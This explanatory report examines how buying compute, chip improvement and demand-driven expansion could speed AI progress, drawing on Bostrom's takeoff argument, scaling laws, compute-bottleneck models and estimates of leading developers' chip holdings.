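# Hardware scaling and rapid AI progress: buying more compute, Moore's law and demand-driven expansion

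## Why might more hardware make AI improve quickly?

Hardware scaling means making an artificial intelligence (AI) system more capable by giving it more computing power, rather than better software or data. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how long it would take to go from a machine that matches a human being in general intelligence to machines vastly more intelligent than all of humanity together. He called this transition the takeoff. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, partly because hardware might be easy to add.

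In 2014 this argument was speculation about machines that nobody knew how to build. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, firms have bought so many AI chips that people can now check parts of the argument against events.

### Counting compute

Compute is computing work, or the capacity to do it. Work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Speed is measured in FLOP per second. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second does about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. Ten thousand such chips running for a hundred days do about 8.6 × 10^25. A developer can therefore reach a given total by using more chips, using faster chips or running the chips for longer.

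Developers use compute for training and inference. To train a model, a program runs huge numbers of examples through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Extra hardware for training can produce a better model, but only after a new training run. Extra hardware for inference takes effect at once, because developers can run more copies of the same model or run it faster. Bostrom's hardware argument mostly concerns inference, since he starts from software that is already intelligent and asks what more computers would add.

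Because chips differ in speed, the research institute Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a common data-centre chip) that would have the same peak speed. Real performance can differ from the peak. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Such estimates often have a wide margin of error. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most companies do not disclose exact sales, so the institute estimates the number of Nvidia and AMD chips from the companies' revenue.

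Chips also take time to go into operation after they are sold. If this takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, or about 12 million if it takes six.

Installed capacity is the stock of all hardware in place on a given date, and additions are what companies sell or install in a year. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 and that additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. These growth rates are close, but they can quickly diverge. A stock that tripled to 20 million chips must have gained about 13 million during the year. If chip makers then sold another 13 million every year and no chips wore out, the stock would grow by two thirds in the first year, by 40 percent in the second, and more slowly after that. Tripling the stock again in that first year would require sales of 40 million. Flat sales would therefore still enlarge the world's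 capacity for years, but capacity can keep growing at a constant rate only if annual sales keep growing too.

### Bostrom's rate equation

In chapter 4 of the book Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here *I* is the system's intelligence and *dI/dt* is the rate at which it rises. *O* is optimization power, the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. *R* is recalcitrance, Bostrom's word for how strongly a system resists improvement. Progress is fast if people apply a lot of skilled effort, if the system is easy to improve, or both. Bostrom conceded that the equation is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms. Katja Grace marked it as true by definition in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), her guide to the chapter for a weekly online reading group she ran. Predicting the speed of progress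 therefore requires additional assumptions about *O* and *R*.

Fast progress does not necessarily imply low recalcitrance. Computer chips improved rapidly for decades, but the industry also kept putting more money and engineers into the work. Bostrom notes that the gain per unit of effort was smaller than the raw trend suggests.

He divides the effort into contributions from the system itself, its developers, and the rest of the world. At first the system's share is tiny. The crossover is his term for the point at which it exceeds the other two combined. Two worked cases show why he considers this point so important.

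In the simpler case, recalcitrance is a constant, *k*, and the system supplies all the effort, so *O* = *I*. Then *dI/dt* = *I/k*, and intelligence grows exponentially.

The more dramatic case begins before the crossover, with a constant outside effort *c* and a system whose capability *I* doubles every 18 months. Constant effort can produce exponential growth only if the system gets easier to improve as it improves, so its recalcitrance *R* must equal 1/*I*. If the system adds its own effort to the outside effort, the rate of improvement becomes (*c* + *I*) × *I*. At the crossover, total effort is twice the outside effort, and the next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Each later doubling is shorter still, and in this model capability becomes infinite 18 months after the crossover. Bostrom offered this as an illustration and added that the assumption about recalcitrance would fail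 near the physical limits of computing, if not before.

Later mathematical work gives some reason for caution about that vertical curve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026)

 shows that growth towards a vertical asymptote is harder to achieve than recent models borrowed from economics would suggest. It also identifies a class of growth that is faster than exponential and still never reaches such an asymptote. Much depends on what the paper calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. Bostrom had made a related point in words: growth that depends on physical construction, such as building new computers, takes longer than growth through software.

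Hardware affects the rate of improvement mainly through recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system. Bostrom considered improving the algorithms, content (what it knows) and hardware of a machine with human-level intelligence. He found the recalcitrance of algorithms hard to predict. Hardware looked more promising, because the software would already work and its owner would only need more machines to run it on. More computers would run more copies, which he called a gain in collective intelligence. Faster computers, or more processors working in parallel, would make each copy think faster. He thought it was less clear whether more computing power would also make a copy think better.

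### Three ways to get more hardware

Grace condenses Bostrom's discussion of hardware into three routes. The book gives the details and the timing.

1. The project buys or rents more computers. This is the soonest. In the short term computing power rises roughly in line with funding, so twice the money buys twice the machines and runs twice as many copies. With cloud services the project need not even wait for delivery. Bostrom thought purchases might easily add several orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten), depending on how little hardware the project used at the start.

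2. Chips get better. This works over the longer run. Bostrom cites Moore's law in the version that has computing power per dollar doubling every 18 months or so, and warns that nobody can count on the trend lasting until human-level AI arrives. He puts advances in the technology at "normally several years". Chips customized for the task might add a further one or two orders of magnitude, but only once.

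3. A surge in demand enlarges the world's installed capacity. When many buyers want computing power, its price rises, existing chip factories produce more, and companies build new ones. Bostrom gives new factories the same several years, though he expected a superintelligent machine to shorten such delays drastically.

A surge in demand for computers would raise hardware prices before it led to more supply. Bostrom describes a competitive market in which investors bid up the price of existing computers until running one more copy of a digital mind costs about as much as that copy earns. Until new capacity became available, a project's money would buy less hardware than before. A project that alone had mastered the technology might avoid some of the price increase, since it would face few rival bidders.

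Timing also limits which kind of takeoff each route could support. Several years is at the long end of a moderate takeoff. Of the three routes, only buying hardware could plausibly matter within days or weeks, and only if the machines already exist and their owners will sell them. Bostrom thought this likely enough to name it "hardware overhang", meaning that there may already be enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies of an AI when the software is developed.

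He was less sure of this than summaries of the book tend to suggest. He wrote that a program that runs on a personal computer could be scaled up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, but one that needs a supercomputer would cost far more to scale. The first human-level machine might come from a large project with expensive hardware, after Moore's law had ended. For these reasons, among others, he did not rule out a slow takeoff.

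### One project, the whole world, and what compute buys

Discussions of hardware often conflate the questions of how much one project can get, how much the world has, and how much capability either amount provides. The answers can differ widely.

OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents, and Epoch AI uses those figures to estimate that the company had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. On these estimates, OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. A single project can outgrow the world's stock by taking a larger share of it, but only until it holds the entire stock. OpenAI used an estimated 10 to 15 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, so acquiring all the rest would have increased its compute seven- to tenfold.

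Epoch AI gives an example of how long such a difference in growth could last. Two leading companies start with a combined 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year, while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, their capacity can't grow much faster than the world's total.

A company's chip purchases can be a poor guide to how much compute its AI researchers have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) distinguishes how much compute exists, who owns it and who uses it. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic rent most of the compute they use. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, but they use much of it for other purposes, such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show, and Google rents much of its compute to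 customers.

Twice as many copies of a model can answer twice as many questions, but their individual answers won't necessarily be better. Bostrom noted that the copies must coordinate to bring their full benefit. A commenter on Grace's guide raised the question of how to measure the gain in intelligence. If one computer can take twice as many square roots as another in the same time, it could be called twice as smart. The same computer could be called smarter by only a fixed amount if it can forecast the weather a fixed number of days further ahead. Exponential growth in hardware could therefore look like exponential growth in intelligence by the first measure and steady growth by the second.

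### Does fast hardware growth single out AI?

Grace laid out Bostrom's case for a quick takeoff in ten steps, adding assumptions she thought the chapter needed but did not state, and said she did not think the argument held. Hardware supports one step in particular, that recalcitrance will probably fall or hold steady around human level. Cheap hardware does not establish the later step she found most controversial, that rapid progress before the crossover would either become explosive or mean that the crossover was near.

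A commenter in the same discussion accepted that hardware might keep improving quickly, but objected that this "doesn't distinguish AI from any other software project". Cheaper chips also help video games, databases and weather models, and none of these has taken off in Bostrom's sense. The commenter also thought that developers would probably use up any spare hardware before AI reached human level, and that it could help only once anyway. The argument for explosive growth would then depend on a huge increase in optimization power, and the commenter saw little evidence in the chapter that one project's effort would come to rival the rest of the world's.

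The objection seems right about Moore's law as a reason to expect a takeoff, since computing prices fell for everyone for decades without causing one. It has less force against buying more compute and demand-driven expansion, because AI's own success can bring in the extra hardware. Hardware additions in 2025 were 2.7 times those in 2024, whereas doubling every 18 months means growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Much of the difference came from buyers who spent more specifically to get AI chips, and makers of database software have not set off a comparable rise in spending.

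Even so, a surge in spending shows only that people expect AI to earn back the money. AI would differ from other software if its abilities kept improving as developers added compute. A payroll program, for example, gains almost nothing from a computer ten times as fast, because it already produces the right payslips.

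## How much capability does extra compute buy?

An AI developer can use extra chips to train a larger model, run more copies of a finished model, let each copy reason for longer, or run more experiments on how to build better models. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper for the research group Forethought, estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months.

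### Larger training runs

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast body of text. Researchers call this stage pre-training and track it with the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. The loss falls as predictions improve, but it never reaches zero because nobody can predict every word a writer will choose.

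A scaling law describes how the loss falls as training compute grows:

$$\text{loss} = E + A \cdot C^{-\alpha}$$

*C* is the training compute, *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and the second term is the reducible loss. Researchers estimate *E*, *A* and α by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results.

With α = 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11 percent, and a thousand times cuts it by about 29 percent. Halving it takes about a million times the compute. The total loss falls by a smaller percentage because it also includes *E*, which extra compute doesn't reduce. If *E* is 1.7 and the reducible loss is 0.3, ten times the compute lowers the total only from 2.00 to 1.97.

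Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential law of this kind in 2020, with an exponent of about 0.05 and no separate term for *E*. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the advice on how to use a given amount of compute, having found that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Their Chinchilla law is still the basic model for pre-training, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

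Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do. It averages over all the tokens in a text, so a decisive step in a proof counts no more than a comma. Small improvements can also compound over a long task. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete about 8 percent of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will complete about 36 percent. The same reduction in loss might instead come from better recall of obscure names, which users would not notice.

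Benchmarks measure ability more directly, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many of them into one score. Cunningham and colleagues infer a relationship from published data on models, equivalent to about 15 ECI points per tenfold increase in training compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. This relationship has held roughly constant across many orders of magnitude. On this index, exponential growth in compute yields steady growth in capability, as in the earlier example of weather forecasts.

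It is unclear whether the relationship holds for the newest models, because data on training compute since 2024 is scarce. Since then, developers have also put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Cunningham and colleagues report that scaling laws for this kind of training remain largely unpublished, so outsiders have little basis for estimating how much a tenfold increase in its compute would improve a model. The improvement could be larger than from a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that selected techniques for improving a model after pre-training helped as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would.

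### A thousand times the compute for one GPT generation

Better algorithms can take the place of some hardware. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the training compute, a developer's existing chips can do the work of three times as many. Effective compute accounts for both hardware and software progress by multiplying physical compute by the gains from better software. As a rule of thumb, Davidson and colleagues estimate that a roughly 1,000-fold increase in effective compute has produced one GPT generation, an improvement as large as that from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

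They estimate that effective compute has recently grown roughly tenfold a year, the product of 4.2-fold annual growth in physical compute and a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, a generation takes three years.

Hardware alone would take much longer to deliver a thousandfold increase. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If training compute grew at this rate and algorithms didn't improve, the increase would take about 7.5 years, since 2.5^7.5 is roughly 1,000. A developer that increased its training compute by a factor of 4.2 a year would need just under five years. To keep that up, it would have to take a growing share of the world's chips or move chips to training from other uses.

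A generation every three years is a rough figure. The rule comes from only a few models, and "one GPT generation" is not a precise quantity. Estimates of software progress also vary. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate of 3x a year for pre-training and others of 3.5x and 10x a year for all AI software.

Hardware and software progress are also hard to separate, because some algorithms save more compute the larger the training run. A new method might halve the compute needed for a small run but cut it by a factor of twenty for a run a thousand times larger. Researchers who compared it with the old method every year, on ever larger runs, would record steady progress in algorithms, even if nobody had invented anything after the first year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses evidence that much of the recorded progress arose in this way. An important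 example is the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the design used in today's language models.

If this is right, some of the gains counted as software progress in effective compute are due to hardware. Hardware growth alone would advance AI by a GPT generation in less than 7.5 years, and stopping that growth would slow software progress too.

### More copies, faster copies and longer reasoning

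Running more processors in parallel makes each copy of a language model think faster, as Bostrom expected for AI, but only up to a point. A model produces one token at a time and needs each token before it can compute the next. To speed up a single copy, a developer must therefore divide the calculation of every token among more chips, which must pass partial results to one another many times per token. Ten sets of chips can run ten copies more easily because the copies don't need to exchange data.

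Suppose 90% of the time for each token goes on calculations that can be split perfectly across chips, and 10% goes on communication that takes the same time however many chips are used. With ten times as many chips, each token takes 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19 of the original time, so the copy runs about five times as fast. Even with unlimited chips, it could run only ten times as fast. In practice, communication may take longer as the number of chips grows, which would lower the limit further.

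The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks a million times the effective compute might provide 1,000 times as many AI copies, each significantly more capable but only four times as fast (cited in Davidson and Houlden, 2025, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*).

A chip's peak speed alone doesn't determine how many copies it can run, either. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its compute had grown 2.6 times.

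Extra copies help less when a project contains steps that must wait for earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that even infinitely many copies of a star AI researcher could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

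A developer can also spend the extra compute on a single problem. The model may write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and submit the best. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance that at least one is right. This helps a lot with computer programs and formal proofs, which a machine can check, but much less when nobody can tell which of the ten answers is correct.

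Long texts can slow a model down as well. In September 2026 Epoch AI measured how long models take to begin answering as their input gets longer. For GPT-5.6 the wait grew with the square of the length, so doubling the text roughly quadrupled it. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 the wait grew almost in proportion to the length.

METR (2026), a group that measures what AI agents can do, compares the returns to spending on agents and on people. On two benchmarks of AI research work, RE-Bench and PaperBench, agents do better than human experts on small budgets and worse on large ones. The returns to extra spending therefore diminish faster for agents than for people, though METR expects this to stop being true at some point.

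A developer can use extra compute to train a better model or to run more copies of the old one. Cunningham and colleagues use older work to estimate roughly how the two compare, and find that one ECI point is worth about 16 to 35 percent more copies. At that rate, the 15 points from ten times the training compute would be worth as much as 9 to 90 times as many copies. This favours training, but the estimate combines two studies of different tasks and different generations of models. A larger model also usually needs more compute to run, so the same chips would support fewer copies.

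### Experiments and research labour

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research and development compute for final training runs and the other 90 percent for experimental work, such as trial runs to see whether a change in a model's design helps.

If AI systems could do the researchers' work, a developer might have vastly more researchers but only as many experiments as its chips allowed. Economists describe this kind of partnership between two inputs with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

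$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

*K* is research compute, *L* is research labour (human or artificial), and *Y* is the pace at which AI software improves. All three equal 1 today. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily compute and labour can replace each other. They are perfect substitutes when ρ = 1 and complements when ρ is below zero, in which case a shortage of either limits what the other can achieve.

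If ρ = −0.2 and compute stays at 1, *L* to the power −0.2 shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and *Y* approaches (1/2)^(−5), which is 32. Unlimited AI researchers would thus make software improve at most about 30 times as fast as today. Ten times the labour gives 2.8 times today's pace, a thousand times gives 10, and even a million times gives only 24.

Ten times the compute raises the ceiling tenfold, to 320, but a developer needs enough labour to benefit fully. With today's labour, progress becomes only 2.8 times as fast, because there are too few researchers to make full use of the compute. With a thousand times the labour, the same increase in compute raises the pace sixfold, from 10 to 60. In this model, extra chips therefore become more valuable to research once AI can do the researchers' work.

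The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. The table also gives the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Maximum pace on today's compute | Maximum pace on ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 20 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 57 |
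| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 320 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 0 | 1 | no limit | no limit |

The ceiling also depends on the weights in the formula. Ho and Whitfill guess that frontier developers spend about two thirds of their research money on compute. If compute gets a weight of two thirds, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to less than 8.

A developer can use extra chips to run AI researchers as well as experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues.

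### How tight is the compute bottleneck?

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that the need to run experiments would soon hold AI researchers back. Among the software fields Epoch AI examined, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress in algorithms. Each was growing about three to four times a year, which suggests that the experiments help produce the progress. Economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7, or a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI thinks that value would be enough to end an acceleration through software alone before efficiency had improved tenfold, and developers would then need more chips. It concedes that the evidence is low quality.

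Epoch AI also argued that programmers had automated much of their work, recently with AI tools, without causing an explosion in research. This argument has weakened as reported productivity gains from AI have risen. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers put their productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's own figure of roughly 4 times for its Claude Mythos Preview model. These gains are self-reported and hard to interpret.

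Forethought thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, in which case limited compute would do little to slow the early stages of an acceleration. It doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply, because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas AI could multiply research labour many thousands of times. Those estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI systems doing research could become smarter and faster too. Eight AI researchers in a survey gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at their company.

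Forethought puts more weight on what AI researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips. They could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, and learn from smaller ones, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. They could also choose routes to better software that need less compute. Forethought therefore finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible, and even one below 30 somewhat implausible. Its range for ρ follows largely from this judgement, which rests on reasoning and conversations with researchers, so someone who finds a ceiling of 10 believable has little reason to accept the range.

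Better algorithms would also let a developer run more experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. One objection is that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and better algorithms would not increase the number of those. Forethought replies that the world has been able to run fewer of these experiments over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. If such large experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

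Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports University of Chicago research that supports the sceptic. The research found that the algorithmic improvements that helped most at large scale also took the most compute to find and validate. A commenter on the piece objected that researchers had first found three of the largest advances, including the transformer, with about an hour of computing on one H100. That is roughly one ten-millionth of the compute used in a current frontier training run. Both claims can be true, since a method can work in a small test and show its full benefit only in a large one. The dispute then depends on how well small tests predict large results.

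In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, so if the two are good substitutes, the companies should have shifted strongly towards compute. A simple version of the model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean there was no ceiling. A version that counted experiments at the scale of frontier models gave −0.10, statistically no different from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

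Both results are weak evidence, because there were only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute. That assumption fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments, which the second version needs to measure. The estimate that OpenAI spent 90 percent of its research and development compute on experiments also implies a very different ratio.

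Limited compute could prevent an explosion even without a ceiling. Forethought argues that at ρ = 0 the returns to software research look high enough for progress to keep accelerating. Ho and Whitfill disagree. At ρ = 0, if compute supplies two thirds of the research input, doubling labour alone raises that input by only 26 percent. This cuts the returns to labour to a third of what they would be if labour were the only input. All their central estimates then fall below the level needed for progress to keep accelerating.

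A more recent calculation also falls short of that level, though by less. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would accelerate with fixed compute if each extra ECI point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 percent since coding agents arrived, and they think this figure has been increasing.

Forethought estimated a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could increase effective compute by a factor of at least 100,000 in under a year. Better evidence would require experiments on research itself. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves the algorithms. They add that testing whether the improvements work at frontier scale would take enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

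## How far can one project scale by buying or renting more chips?

Bostrom thought a project might easily add several orders of magnitude of computing power by buying it, depending on how little it used at the start. Suppose a project uses a share *s* of the world's AI compute, *W*. It has *sW* and can never have more than *W*, so by taking all the rest it can grow by a factor of at most

$$\frac{W}{sW} = \frac{1}{s}$$

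A project with 0.01 percent of the world's compute could grow 10,000-fold (four orders of magnitude) by buying or renting the rest, while a project with 10 percent could grow only tenfold (one order of magnitude).

This ceiling applies at a single date. If the world's stock grows by a factor *g* over some period, the project can grow by at most *g*/*s*. Its actual growth is the growth of the stock multiplied by the growth of its share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute rose about 4.5-fold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, so OpenAI's share rose by a factor of only 1.5. Most of OpenAI's growth was possible because the industry was making far more chips for everyone.

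A small project would run out of money long before it could use all the world's chips. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, so a project with 0.01 percent of them would have 1,600. At $2 per H100-hour, those would cost $28 million a year. A hundred times as many would cost $2.8 billion a year, and the world's entire stock would cost $280 billion, even if the extra demand didn't raise the price.

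A newcomer with rich backers can still go a long way. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and in 2024 it trained a model on 20,000 H100s rented from the cloud company Oracle. By the end of 2025 it had more than 600,000 H100-equivalents, about 30 times as many. (SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has since bought xAI, which is now SpaceXAI.)

### What the leading developers have

Epoch AI has estimated the compute of the five developers it believes had the most, all of them American. The last column of the table applies the 1/*s* ceiling to the earlier estimates of 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide at the end of 2025.

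| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Maximum growth from taking all the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 7–9× |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 8–10× |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 10–13× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 12–16× |
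| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 20–26× |

The world's chip stock and OpenAI's capacity have to be compared at the same date. Epoch AI estimates that the world had 20.2 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of March 2026. Dividing that by OpenAI's capacity in December 2025 gives a ceiling of almost 12, which is too high because OpenAI also added chips in those three months.

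OpenAI's figures are the firmest, although the company has disclosed only its electrical power, which was 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Converting power into computing speed requires guessing which chips it was using. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 and its supporting equipment draw about 1,450 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but computes as fast as 2.5 H100s. One gigawatt therefore runs 690,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 1.2 million H100s. Because newer chips do more computing per watt, OpenAI's compute could grow 17-fold in two years while its power grew less than tenfold.

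Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its spending on cloud services. This gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to the estimate from power, and 506,000 for the end of 2024, well above the estimate from power. If the spending figures are right, OpenAI's compute grew only 3.2-fold in 2025, and its share of the world's stock of compute hardly rose.

The estimate for Anthropic starts with a memo from OpenAI to its investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. OpenAI is a competitor, so it is not an ideal source, and Anthropic spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. But one Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic at the end of 2025, so a total of around a million is plausible.

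The estimates for Google and Meta are uncertain because it is unclear how each company divides its chips between its AI lab and other uses. Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running, and Epoch AI thinks DeepMind used between a third and two thirds of them. Meta had about 1.7 million, and its lab may have used between a third and four fifths of them. The top four could therefore be in a different order than the table shows.

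The ceiling also falls as a developer's share of the world's compute grows. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and Epoch AI expected its capacity to grow roughly fourfold again. If the world's stock triples in the same year, OpenAI's share will rise from about 11 percent to between 14 and 15 percent, and its ceiling will fall from ninefold to sevenfold.

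A developer would have to persuade the chips' owners to sell or rent them long before it reached that ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Several of these hyperscalers (owners of very large data centres) make competing models. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, which cites a report in The Wall Street Journal, Anthropic stated in a draft prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly saw it as a competitor and had been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needed.

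### How a project gets more chips

The fastest way for a project to get more compute for research is to reassign chips that serve customers, since those chips are already installed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic runs all its compute as one shared pool, so it can presumably reassign chips quickly.

Moving compute from serving users to research yields only a small gain, though. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, so it could at most have doubled its research compute. Anthropic spent at least two thirds of its compute budget in the first half of 2026 on training, research and internal use, so it could have increased that amount by at most 50 percent. Doing so would also have given up $16.3 billion of revenue, nearly twice its compute bill for those six months.

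DeepMind could slightly more than double its compute by taking all of Google's chips, and Meta's AI lab could nearly double its compute by taking all of Meta's. Google would then have to cut off its cloud customers, including Anthropic, and Meta would have to do without the systems that select its ads.

A single training run can grow by a larger factor than a developer's total compute can. If final runs take only 10 percent of research compute, as in the earlier estimate for OpenAI, the company could put up to ten times as much into one run by stopping its experiments. It would then have no compute left to test whether the new model's design worked.

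A project without spare chips can rent them by the hour. Cloud companies sell unused capacity on the spot market, but they can usually take the chips back at short notice. This suits a team that needs a thousand chips for a week, but the spot market is unlikely to provide a million, because large customers reserve chips for years. The industry analysts SemiAnalysis describe five-year contracts as typical. Heavy buying also raises prices. The hourly price of renting a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that Nvidia sells, rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

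Large developers therefore sign long contracts and wait for the capacity. In September 2025, news outlets reported that Meta would pay the cloud company CoreWeave $14.2 billion for capacity through 2031. Epoch AI calculates from CoreWeave's accounts that Meta was paying at most about a third of the full annual rate in early 2026. CoreWeave once took about three months to install new hardware but only weeks by late 2025, so installation can explain only part of such a delay.

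Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and some of its commitments reach much further. According to the prospectus for its stock-market listing, its compute commitments totalled up to $567 billion (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* adds that $417 billion of this was for agreements starting in 2026 or 2027, and the remaining $125–150 billion was for capacity due between 2028 and 2031. A developer can therefore wait five years for some of the chips it has committed to pay for. By 10 November the company had raised its disclosed commitments to about $900 billion.

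Developers can also arrange their own data centres. Anthropic has begun to lease chips directly and place them in buildings that other companies power and operate. It still owns very little. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

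### Colossus 1: built in months, rented in weeks

Building and renting are the two quickest ways to add a whole site, and Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how fast they can be. xAI built it, and a competitor later rented all of it.

xAI put the data centre in a former Electrolux appliance factory. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024, using satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings. By 11 August about 25,000 H100-equivalents were running, and by 2 September there were 100,000. That took 131 days and cost an estimated $5.3 billion.

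This is close to the 122 days that measuredai reports for the project in *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. But measuredai also reports that the cluster came online in July, which is hard to reconcile with only a quarter of the chips running in mid-August.

xAI doubled the site to 200,000 H100-equivalents by February 2025 and reached 276,000 in July, at a total cost of $12.9 billion. Then the number fell. Workers were replacing the cooling equipment that autumn, and Epoch AI estimates that the site could run only 209,000 until November.

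On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1. The deal gave it more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts within the month, according to Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using the chips by 1 June. The site's compute equaled 23 percent of what Anthropic had in total at the end of 2025.

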